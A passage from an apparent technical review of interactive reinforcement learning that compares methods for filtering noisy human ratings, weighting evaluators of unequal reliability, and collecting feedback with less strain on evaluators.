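Labels based on the window average contradict each other for the move rated 8, so TAMER learns that it is worth about zero. The pairs are consistent because they all fit a single order, with the 8 below the 9s and above the rest. Under a window average, a move that is only slightly worse than those around it is labeled "bad", so about half of an agent's moves are punished even when all of them are good.

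The window average also works badly when an evaluator leaves the pointer in one place. A rating equal to the average counts as bad, so an evaluator who gives the same high rating 20 times in a row ends up punishing the agent. Pref-GUIDE would treat those ratings as ties.

A poor choice of window length probably doesn't explain the result, because Yu and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 200 before settling on 20. But the studies also differ in their tasks, their learning algorithms and how much time a window covers. A window of 20 robot clips lasts a minute, while a window in Pref-GUIDE lasts five seconds. Running STEADY, the window average and the paired comparisons on GUIDE's recordings would show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

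### CANDERE-COACH: flipping suspicious labels

A filter for binary feedback can try to find the wrong labels and reverse them. Li and colleagues do this in CANDERE-COACH, which adds a noise detector to Deep COACH. They assume that each action in each state has one correct label, that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and that this probability is known and constant.

The detector is a small neural network that predicts whether an action deserves praise. Li and colleagues first train it on a few labels known to be correct. During training, it then processes each batch of stored labels in four steps:

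1. It calculates a loss for each label, equal to $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to that label. If it expects praise with 90% probability, praise has a loss of 0.11 and criticism a loss of 2.30.
2. It keeps the labels with the smallest losses. With a flip rate of 30%, it keeps 70% of the batch.
3. It reverses the labels with the largest losses.
4. The agent's policy and the detector itself both learn from the kept and reversed labels.

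Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a large loss early in training suggests a mistake.

Li and colleagues compared it with two versions of Deep COACH, one with the same clean labels loaded into its memory and one without. A program gave the feedback, and the number of labels was limited.

| Task | Clean labels needed | With 30% of labels flipped | With 40% flipped |
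| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | 20 to 25 | Learned well | Learned, but unstably |
| Door Key | 12 | Beat Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander | 150 | Reached the success mark of 200 | Best result, but below 200 |

The detector has to keep learning after its initial training. In Cart Pole, with 30% of labels flipped and 25 clean examples, a detector that stopped learning at that point left about 30% of labels wrong, the same share as with no filter. When it kept learning, only about 5% of the labels that reached the agent were wrong, which makes a single filtered label about as reliable as a majority vote of 15 unfiltered ones. The improvement was much less dependable when 40% of labels were flipped, as the share of correct labels fell and then fluctuated.

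Reversing the suspicious labels also helped, and without this step the method failed in Lunar Lander even at 30% noise. When the initial examples contained errors, the full method still worked in Cart Pole with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, but its performance began to deteriorate at 30%. A version built on Deep TAMER gave similar results, so the filter doesn't depend on COACH.

The filter needs to know the flip rate, which is hard to establish for a human evaluator. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels are wrong but the filter is set for 30. Even if it ranks the 10 wrong labels as the most suspicious, the other 20 it flags are correct. If it reverses the 20 most suspicious labels, it corrects 10 and makes 10 others wrong. It discards the remaining 10 it flagged, so the agent learns from 90 labels of which 10 are wrong, which is slightly worse than using no filter. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), a master's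 thesis on the same approach, proposes a way to estimate the flip rate from the labels and tests it in Cart Pole with sets of 500 and 5,000 labels.

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) argues more generally about such filters that low trust in a label does not show that its replacement is reliable. If a binary label is wrong, its opposite must be right, but a suspicious label may not be wrong. Reversing it is better than keeping it only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. For scalar feedback, even knowing that a rating is wrong is not enough to determine the right one.

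The filter does worst when errors follow a pattern. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly criticises backtracking out of dead ends 80% of the time and praises it the other 20%. Unless the clean examples cover backtracking, the detector learns to predict criticism for it. The praise then has the larger loss, so the filter reverses the only correct labels and raises the error rate for backtracking from 80% towards 100%.

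In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this kind of error with programs that compared clips of simulated robots. The programs made mistakes mainly on certain comparisons, such as those between two similar clips. RIME, a leading filter, flags labels that conflict with its reward model. It did much worse under some of these error patterns, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings.

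However, not every error pattern was harder to detect than random flips. When the errors depended on how forcefully the robots moved their joints, RIME performed better than with random flips in one walking task, but worse in another at high error rates. A filter's performance on random flips is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle a person's mistakes.

### REPaIR: checking ratings against the task's own reward

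A filter can detect an evaluator's misconceptions only if it has a source of information besides the evaluator. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz use the environment's reward, which they assume is correct. Their filter, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), estimates where in the task an evaluator's feedback is wrong. For example, a person who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may give bad feedback near the limit and good feedback everywhere else.

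For each action in each state, REPaIR stores the best return of any episode that included it, $R_{\max}(s,a)$. It then sets its trust in praise for that action to

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all the stored values. Its trust in criticism of the same action is $1 - t$. Feedback with high trust stays as it is, feedback with very low trust gets reversed, and REPaIR ignores anything in between.

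Suppose the stored returns in a maze run from −30 to 2. A turn that once appeared in an episode with a return of 2 has $t = 1$, so REPaIR accepts praise for it and changes criticism to praise. A turn whose best episode returned −14 has $t = 0.5$. This falls between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85 that the researchers used for one of their learners, so with those thresholds REPaIR ignores any feedback on the turn.

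The researchers tested REPaIR in a simulated task of placing four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states. They added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with an environment's reward. All three methods have a setting for how far to trust the evaluator. They tried ten values of this setting without REPaIR but used a single value with REPaIR.

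| States with correct feedback | Policy Shaping | TAMER, following the evaluator some of the time | TAMER, adding weighted predicted ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Better than 10, worse than 0 | Better than 8, worse than 0 | Better than 10, worse than 0 |
| 80% | Better than 5, worse than 2 | Better than 0, worse than 4 | Better than 3, worse than 3 |
| 100% | Better than 6, worse than 3 | Better than 3, worse than 5 | Better than 1, worse than 6 |

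Each cell shows how many of the ten unfiltered settings the filtered learner significantly beat or lost to. REPaIR clearly helps when most feedback is wrong, but it can hurt when the feedback is good. Despite the impressive results when 40% of states had correct feedback, none of the filtered learners significantly beat ordinary Q-learning at that level, which ignored the evaluator and used only the environment's reward. They did so only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or 80% for one of the TAMER methods.

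On a real robot that had to grasp a cup, Policy Shaping with REPaIR scored higher on average than Policy Shaping alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44) with only five runs of each. The feedback came from a camera system, not a person, and the camera lost sight of the cup when the arm blocked its view.

REPaIR would have trouble in Find Treasure because it relies on seeing the same state and action again, and the maze game has image inputs and random starting points. A lucky start can also give a bad move a high return, which later failures never lower because REPaIR stores only the best one. Early in training, when the agent most needs the evaluator, nearly every episode may return about −30, so the stored returns can't be used to tell one move from another.

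Because REPaIR judges ratings against the environment's reward, it is also unsuitable for tasks where the evaluator knows something the reward leaves out. If the reward counts only successful grasps and an evaluator criticises a robot for moving jerkily, REPaIR will eventually treat that justified criticism as a mistake.

### When a filter removes a real opinion

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three ways a good trainer deliberately changes ratings. Trainers can praise an action less as the agent masters it, which saves effort. They can vary the size of a rating to show how much an action improves or worsens the agent's behaviour. They can also praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticise it once the agent can do better. A filter that assumes a fixed standard may treat any of these changes as noise.

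STEADY can treat fading praise as criticism. If the positive and negative groups are equally large and average 0.6 and −0.2, the boundary between them is 0.2. When an evaluator's praise for a well-learned turn has faded to 0.1, STEADY therefore treats it as criticism, whereas COACH would treat the raw 0.1 as slight encouragement.

Pref-GUIDE handles gradually fading praise well because ratings drift very little within the five-second windows it compares, but it ignores how far apart two ratings are. Apart from ties, a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 1.5 produce the same label, so a serious mistake looks no worse than a small one unless it also loses more comparisons.

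The switch from praise to criticism causes the most trouble. In the earlier example of a junction with three exits (expected returns of −8 for a dead end, −2 for a long way round and 2 for a short cut), the evaluator first praises the long way round and later criticises it. CANDERE-COACH allows only one correct label for that move, so it tends to reverse whichever label differs from its detector's prediction. This makes the filter a poor fit for COACH, which depends on labels that change in this way.

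How REPaIR treats a rating depends on its thresholds. If the best stored returns for the three exits equal those expected returns, trust in praise for the long way round is 0.6 and trust in criticism is 0.4. REPaIR ignores both opinions with the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, but keeps both with the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 that the researchers used for Policy Shaping in simulation.

Removing a rising standard isn't always harmful. It can help TAMER and GUIDE's reward model, which look for one fixed value for each action.

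Before applying a filter, researchers could check when the suspicious ratings occur and whether they are too harsh or too generous. Random slips should occur throughout a session and include both undeserved praise and undeserved criticism. If most of the suspicious ratings come late, are harsher than the earlier ones and concern behaviour that the agent has already improved on, the evaluator's standards have probably risen, though a general drift towards strictness could produce a similar pattern.

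## Combining evaluators of unequal reliability

A filter applied to only one person's ratings can't detect a mistake that person makes every time. Comparing those ratings with other evaluators' can reveal the mistake, provided the others don't make it too. But a plain average gives the least accurate evaluator as much influence as the most accurate, so researchers have looked for ways to weight each evaluator's ratings by reliability.

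### Advise: what a label is worth

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked out how far an agent should trust a person who is sometimes wrong. In their algorithm, Advise, an evaluator labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability $C$, the evaluator's consistency. If an action has $D$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action is

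$$\frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

| Consistency | $D=1$ | $D=2$ | $D=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

An evaluator with a consistency of 0.5 provides no information, however many labels they give. One with a consistency of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the learner can reverse every label. Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones provide the same information as two "right" labels alone.

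The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from the environment's reward. Suppose its experience favours the right-hand exit of a junction by 60% to 40%, but an evaluator with a consistency of 0.8 has praised the left-hand exit twice. The products are 0.4 × 0.94 for left and 0.6 × 0.06 for right, so the agent now gives left a probability of about 91%.

The same multiplication can combine people. If an evaluator with a consistency of 0.8 calls a move good and another with 0.6 calls it bad, the probability that it is good is

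$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

In effect, each evaluator casts a vote with a weight of $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$, where $C$ is their consistency. The weight is 1.39 for a consistency of 0.8 and 0.41 for 0.6, so it takes four evaluators with a consistency of 0.6 to outvote one with 0.8.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a single simulated evaluator in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is equal to learning without feedback. When the evaluator labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and the best of three methods that turn labels into rewards scored 0.58. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01 and the other methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87. (The paper's table swaps the settings for two conditions, but its text identifies the results for inconsistent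 labels.) Advise did little harm because it accounted for the labels' low accuracy, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback.

### Estimating consistency during training

Nobody knows a real evaluator's consistency in advance. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong estimates of consistency when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 made learning faster in both games, but they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are scarce.

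Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, let the agent estimate each evaluator's consistency as it learns. The method alternates between two steps: it estimates how likely each action is to be the best, then checks how often the evaluator's labels agree with that estimate. For one action, the new consistency is

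$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, $P_1$ is the current probability that the action is the best one, and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and its own experience makes it 90% sure that one of them is better. An evaluator has given that action eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and hasn't labelled the other. The method starts with a consistency estimate of 0.5, so at first the labels have no effect on $P_1$. The first update raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. At that value the labels count as strong evidence, so $P_1$ rises to nearly 1 and the consistency estimate settles at 0.80.

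The result depends on the agent's initial belief about which action is correct. If the agent had no preference between the actions, the estimate would stay at 0.5. If it gave the wrong action a 90% probability of being correct, the estimate would settle at 0.20, and the agent would start to reverse a good evaluator's labels.

To limit this risk, Yamagata and colleagues average the estimates over many situations and give more weight to those where the agent has learned larger values and received more labels. That might not be enough in Find Treasure, where the agent loses a point at every step. Its values can therefore grow large long before it has learned which moves lead to the chest.

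The main experiment used Pac-Man and eight simulated evaluators with consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each evaluator labelled about one action in five. The estimated consistencies converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every evaluator.

A calculation shows why knowing the consistencies helps so much. Suppose the evaluators have consistencies of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, each of them labels the same action once, and their errors are independent. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, each way of combining the labels gives the correct answer this often:

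| How the learner combines the eight labels | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote (ties decided at random) | 62% |
| Only the best evaluator | 90% |
| Weighted vote, ignoring the four worst | 91% |
| Weighted vote, reversing evaluators below 0.5 | 94% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving bad evaluators less weight, and much less comes from reversing their labels. This is reassuring because people who are wrong 80% of the time are probably rare outside simulations. They would have to confuse the buttons, completely misunderstand the task or intend harm. The table also shows that the other seven evaluators add little to an excellent one if the learner can identify that person.

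*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) updated the method to track how uncertain each estimate is. In a test with one simulated evaluator, an agent that always assumed a consistency of 0.8 did badly when the true value was different, while an agent that estimated the consistency did well at every value tested. The best result came when the assumed value was correct, so estimating the value works less well than already knowing it. The paper lists collecting data from people as future work.

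### Judging evaluators by their agreement

Yamagata's method can compare labels with what the agent has learned from the environment's reward. When that reward is missing or very rare, a system can only compare evaluators with one another.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, built such a system, in which the combined labels replace the environment's reward entirely. It keeps two running totals for each evaluator: $\alpha$ for evidence in their favour and $\beta$ for evidence against. If the system assumes at the start that an evaluator is right half the time, their trust is

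$$P = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 2}$$

A new evaluator therefore has a trust of 0.5, and one with totals of 8 and 2 has 0.75.

Multiplying probabilities, as Advise does, doesn't work when every evaluator starts at 0.5, because the result is 0.5 whatever they answer and nobody would ever gain or lose trust. Guo and colleagues therefore begin with a vote weighted by trust and shift towards multiplication as evidence accumulates. If three of five new evaluators praise an action, the vote gives it a 0.6 probability of being right and 0.4 of being wrong. The difference, 0.2, is counted in favour of each of the three who praised it and against each of the other two.

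In tests on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated evaluators, each of whom answered about 10% of the questions, the combination was nearly always more accurate than a majority vote, a weighted vote or multiplication alone. Just over half of the comparisons were statistically significant after correction. Voting did slightly better only when all the evaluators were equally reliable and their accuracy was below 75%. In that case, any differences in reliability that the system estimates are errors.

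The system also stores its verdict on each action. When the action comes up again, the system is more likely to request new labels if the verdict's confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.2, for example, the chance is 80%. It adds any new labels to the old ones.

In a maze with cliffs and five simulated evaluators, this review system produced better policies than permanently keeping the first verdict when the evaluators' average accuracy was between 55% and 90%. It also beat asking for new labels after every action, which used about ten times as much feedback. Without a review, a wrong verdict could trap the agent in a loop. Asking for new labels every time got agents out of loops, but it also replaced correct verdicts with wrong ones.

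It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. If two people's errors are independent, they agree on a share of labels equal to

$$\frac{1 + (2C_1 - 1)(2C_2 - 1)}{2}$$

Suppose three evaluators have consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first and second agree on 74% of labels, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. A researcher who knows only these percentages can solve for the consistencies but will get two solutions. One is the original values, and the other is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether the evaluators are usually right or usually wrong.

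*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this idea to larger groups of people who compare pairs of clips. The method uses the pattern of agreement to weight each person's vote. Its experiments simulated groups of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom were wrong in 15% to 40% of comparisons. The weighted vote usually produced better agents than a majority vote, particularly when some members were much less accurate than others.

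In live training, two people rarely judge the same moment. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the need for shared clips by training one reward model on everyone's comparisons together with a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where $R$ is the total predicted reward of a clip. If a person's choices usually fit the model, their trust becomes positive. It moves towards zero if their choices look random and becomes negative if they consistently choose the opposite.

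This method has the same ambiguity as the three evaluators above. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the agent would then learn to do what people dislike. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable people outnumber those who consistently give reversed answers. When this was true in their synthetic tests, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time.

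Estimates of evaluators' reliability can be poor even when they rank the evaluators correctly. *REALM* (2026), a paper on training language models from unreliable labels, presents a method that learns one expertise value per annotator. The method always ranked the annotators correctly, but on a task with only two possible answers, it estimated one annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Labels of "right" and "wrong" have the same drawback, because wrong answers often coincide by chance when there are only two options.

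### Pref-GUIDE Voting

Except for one demonstration outside reinforcement learning, these tests relied on simulated people. Ji and Chen had recordings from GUIDE's 50 evaluators, and they combined them without estimating anyone's reliability. Their method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, starts from the 50 separate reward models that Pref-GUIDE Individual trains on comparisons of nearby moments. It then relabels the pairs of clips in four steps:

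1. Each of the 50 models scores both clips in a pair, including clips from other people's sessions.
2. A model votes 1 if it prefers the first clip, 0 if it prefers the second and 0.5 if the scores are nearly equal.
3. The average of the 50 votes becomes the pair's label.
4. A final reward model learns from these labels and guides the agent after the evaluator has left.

If 35 models choose the first clip, 10 choose the second and 5 choose neither, the label is 37.5/50 = 0.75. A label that can take any value between 0 and 1 is called a soft label. A majority vote would turn both this result and a 26 to 24 split into a 1, so the final model would be trained to treat a near tie like a unanimous vote.

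Ji and Chen report these results:

| Compared with | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUIDE's own reward model | Voting better | Voting better | Voting better |
| Hand-designed reward | No such reward | Voting better | Voting better |
| Majority vote of the same models | Voting better | Voting better | Voting better |
| One model trained on everyone's pooled data | Pooling better | Voting better | Voting better |

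The advantage over GUIDE is unsurprising because GUIDE's reward model learns from one person. In a maze game, that person gives ten minutes of ratings, while 50 people give more than eight hours in total. The comparison shows that more feedback helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from voting.

Beating the hand-designed reward is more impressive, but it doesn't mean that the crowd understands the task better than experts do. The hand-designed reward measures only a few things, such as the distance to the target, and a better-designed reward might have beaten the crowd. The voting agents had also started out with live guidance from a person.

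Pooling is the fairest comparison because it uses the same people's feedback. Ji and Chen think it did worse in the mazes because different people gave similar clips conflicting labels. Voting has the same conflicts but turns them into an explicit degree of agreement for each pair. But it relies on each person's model to judge clips they never saw. This may be why pooling did better in Bowling, though nobody has tested that explanation. Each evaluator in Bowling gave only five minutes of feedback, and each separate model had half as much data to learn from.

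### Does the evaluators' ability stop mattering?

With voting, agents trained on feedback from the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores (the Top 15 condition) did about as well as agents trained on feedback from all 50. Ji and Chen conclude that the method makes performance less sensitive to the quality of individual feedback.

But the two conditions may have used the same voters. The published algorithm takes votes from 50 models, and the paper doesn't specify a smaller group for the Top 15 condition, although one sentence mentions training on just the top 15. If all 50 models voted in both conditions, the conditions differed only in whose agents continued training and whose clips the models relabelled. Similar scores would then be unsurprising and would not show whether voters' ability matters.

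The same doubt applies to the finding that voting left more evaluators with high-performing agents. If every agent learns from the same 50 voters, the design itself makes each agent depend less on its own evaluator.

A better test would train three sets of agents from the same saved starting points, one with votes from the 15 highest scorers, one with votes from the 15 lowest scorers and one with votes from 15 people chosen at random. If all three sets did equally well, ability would matter little to the vote. The test would need no new human feedback.

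Ji and Chen explain their result differently. They think voting dilutes the noise from less consistent evaluators while keeping what is useful in their feedback. The vote counts discussed earlier give this little support, because the models of high and low scorers voted for the winning label almost equally often. Voting therefore had little ability-related noise to remove. Its benefit probably came from correcting errors that occur in every evaluator's model.

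In Find Treasure, Pref-GUIDE Individual did better than GUIDE with the top 15 but slightly worse with all 50, even though the top and bottom groups had practically identical shares of winning votes. The votes record only which clip a model scores higher, not by how much. Low scorers' models might therefore rank clips well but give scores of the wrong size, which would affect an agent that adds those scores to the environment's reward.

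### Mistakes that evaluators share

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if people make their mistakes independently. When two evaluators with a consistency of 0.8 praise the same move, Advise's rule gives a 94% chance that it is good. If both had read the same misleading instruction and always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 80%. If ten such evaluators praised the move, the rule would give odds of about a million to one, when the true odds would be four to one.

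Even a modest overlap greatly reduces the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.2, then 50 voters are worth only

$$\frac{50}{1 + 49 \times 0.2} \approx 4.6$$

independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than five. The 50 models in Pref-GUIDE Voting very likely share some errors, because they all judge the same short clips. None of them can see that a character has been pacing at a junction for eight seconds, so they can be unanimous and wrong.

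Weighting evaluators by agreement can make a shared mistake worse. If seven of ten evaluators wrongly believe that backing out of a dead end is bad play, Guo's system reduces the weight of the other three each time the agent does it. Their labels then count for less on every other move too, including those they judge most accurately. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of their evaluators do better than chance, but this may be false for one kind of move even if it is true overall. Yamagata's method is safer here, because the agent's repeated success in finding the chest after backtracking is evidence against the majority's labels.

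### Disagreement that isn't error

All the methods that estimate reliability assume there is one right answer, or at least one that most people share. In the earlier example of a kitchen robot, users disagree about whether it should carry drinks over the stove, and neither side is mistaken.

When evaluators split evenly, a vote like Pref-GUIDE's produces a label of 0.5, the same as if nobody cared which route the robot took. A method based on agreement may classify people with minority preferences as unreliable. The signed trust values of Hosseini and colleagues could be worse for them, because a person who wants the opposite of what most people want in nearly every comparison gets a negative trust value. The model then uses that person's choices as evidence for the behaviour they dislike.

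Chhan and colleagues try to distinguish evaluators who have a different goal from careless ones, whose errors are scattered. Evaluators who share a different goal disagree with the majority but agree with one another. In a simulated proof of concept, their method used this pattern to separate a minority viewpoint from noise. A designer could then train a different agent for each group, though the method doesn't determine which group's wishes a shared robot should follow. It would also be hard to tell a different goal from a shared misunderstanding with this method, since both produce the same pattern.

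### Reliability that changes

Most of these systems give each evaluator a single reliability value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a limitation because the value stays the same in every context. Suppose an evaluator is right about 95% of moves in open corridors but only 55% of moves near dead ends. If both are equally common, the evaluator's average consistency is 0.75. With this average, two "right" labels near a dead end imply a 90% chance that the action is the best, when the correct figure is 60%. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of similar situations, but this leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

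Reliability can also change during a session if an evaluator gets tired or stops paying attention. Yamagata and colleagues allow for this by gradually discounting older evidence, which gives their estimate a memory of roughly 50 updates, but they tested only evaluators whose consistency stayed constant.

Even that memory is too long to track a short lapse. Suppose an evaluator's consistency drops from 0.9 to 0.5 for 20 labels, or ten seconds at GUIDE's pace. If every update has equal weight, the estimate falls only to about 0.77 by the end of the lapse. The system therefore gives random labels too much weight during the lapse, and gives good labels too little for a while after the evaluator starts watching again.

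A shorter memory would react faster but make the estimate much less precise. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a ten-minute session might contain only about 63 independent judgements. If all of them could be compared with the correct answers, the standard error for a consistency of 0.8 would be 0.05. Using only the last minute, it would be about 0.16, too large to distinguish an evaluator at 0.8 from one at 0.6.

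## Collecting feedback with less strain on the evaluator

Filtering and voting are meant to repair ratings after people have given them. A designer can also change the evaluator's task so that people make fewer errors. GUIDE's evaluators had to watch continuously and keep a numerical rating up to date. A designer could relax either demand, but would usually get less feedback, slower feedback or less informative feedback.

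### Who starts the rating

A system could prompt people for ratings at intervals, or wait until they have something to say, instead of recording a rating at every decision as GUIDE does. But prompts can be tiresome. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a learning agent's constant questions bored and frustrated people, some of whom reported that they "turn their brain off".

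Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two approaches in virtual reality at the German Aerospace Center. Their 44 participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them, crossing the paths of two other robots. As a secondary task, participants rated the robot by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or thumbs down in a window. For 21 participants, the window appeared at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

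In sessions of up to 15 minutes, prompted participants gave 9.2 ratings on average and unprompted participants gave 5.2. Scores on a workload questionnaire showed no credible difference between the groups, although the interval was wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction.

The extra ratings contained less information. Participants' later reports of how safe they had felt matched their ratings much better when they had chosen when to rate. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on a log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the effect is probably real but could be small or very large. Prompted ratings were 93% positive, with roughly 14 complaints in 194 ratings, while self-started ratings were 78% positive, with roughly 27 complaints in 120.

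Coroiu and colleagues suggest that prompted people judged what had just happened and approved of it, even if the robot had come too close a minute earlier. They also caution that the prompt coincided with the completion of a task, which may have encouraged approval, and that the robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient". The wording was the same for both groups, but the timing affected only the prompted group and could explain much of the difference. Prompts just after a near miss might have worked far better.

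The researchers also excluded four people who gave no ratings. If those people were free to choose when to rate, the comparison leaves out the worst outcome of that design. Because the robot used ordinary navigation software and never learned from the ratings, we also don't know which set of ratings would have trained a better agent. When people choose when to rate, the gaps in their ratings depend on the robot's behaviour. A few prompts at random moments could fill those gaps.

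### How often to ask

Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often a program gave feedback to agents learning to reach a target with a simulated robot arm. If the program checked a move and found that it took the hand further from the target, it reported a mistake, and the agent undid the move and tried another. The researchers set the chance of a check at values from 0 to 99% and trained 20 agents at each setting.

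No single frequency was best. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the share of missed targets was than for agents with no teacher. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Arm and stage of training | 10% of moves checked | 50% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small humanoid's arm, four joints, early | −28.5 | −33.8 | −49.8 |
| Same arm, best result in training | No significant difference | No significant difference | +3.2 |
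| Industrial arm, seven joints, partway | −14.5 | −16.4 | +61.2 |
| Same arm, best result in training | −2.8 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

Harnack and colleagues think very frequent correction can make training too easy, because the agent rarely experiences the consequences of a bad move and then has to cope without a teacher in the test. On one arm, they started with no feedback and raised the frequency to 50% and then 99%. These agents learned quickly at first and also did well in the end. But they chose this schedule after seeing the results for fixed frequencies, so a designer can't learn from it how to find a good schedule for a new task.

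This teacher has no fatigue or lapses of attention. Its main error is systematic, since it would rate any detour around an obstacle as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that more feedback can worsen an agent's performance even when giving feedback takes no effort, but it doesn't show whether people judge better when a system asks them less often.

A rough calculation suggests that asking less often might cost GUIDE little. Earlier, an assumed correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring errors reduced 1,200 ratings to about 63 independent ones. With one rating every five seconds, there would be only 120, but the correlation between neighbours would fall to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35:

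$$120 \times \frac{1-0.35}{1+0.35} \approx 58$$

Cutting the number of ratings by 90% would lose only about 8% of the information about average quality. The evaluator could rest or think between ratings. But nine in ten moves would have no rating of their own, and the learner could no longer compare one move with the next.

### Advice instead of ratings

An evaluator judges the move the agent has just made, while an adviser tells the agent what to do next. Bignold and colleagues compared the two roles in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Of twenty students with no experience of machine learning, ten pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the last action, and ten pressed a key to recommend left or right for the next one. Both groups had about half a second per step to respond and could skip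 any step.

Advisers were almost twice as accurate as evaluators. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the evaluators can't have been right much more than half the time, which is close to what random key presses would achieve. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, even with only ten people in each group (t = 14.6). Advisers also gave input on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). As a share of the steps available, they gave input almost twice as often, but that difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.11). The researchers called it significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results.

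Late key presses probably explain much of the gap in accuracy. The best direction in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one step to the next, so advice that arrives a step late is still correct. A late evaluation lands on a different action. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among its three actions (left, right and coasting), one of which is best. If every evaluation arrives one step late, it is correct only when both actions were best or neither was:

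$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Advisers made most of their mistakes where the best direction changes, while evaluators made theirs throughout the valley. Correcting for delay, as GUIDE does, might therefore have made the evaluators look much better. The benefit of advice is that it still works when nobody has measured the delay, provided the right action changes slowly.

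Advice can also carry more information than a rating. Naming the best of eight actions provides three bits, compared with one for a verdict of good or bad. Here the advisers had only two keys, which also provide one bit, so their advantage came from accuracy.

The drawback is that an adviser has to know the solution, and the researchers had explained it to everyone beforehand. Most people in the Deep TAMER study trained a Bowling agent that played better than they did. If they had told it what to do at each step, they might well have held it back.

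### Comparisons with a slider

Choosing between two recorded clips doesn't show how much better one is. Wilde and colleagues let people indicate this with a slider, and compared the slider with a simpler question that offered three answers: the first clip, the second, or about equal.

In simulation, the robot learned a user's preferences more accurately from slider answers than from choices. Two experiments, with 18 and 14 people, found a similar advantage. Participants answered ten questions of each kind about a robot serving a drink, and the researchers tested how well the learned preferences predicted ten new answers. In the second experiment, on average, the model trained on slider answers gave each new answer about 5.6 times as much probability as the model trained on choices.

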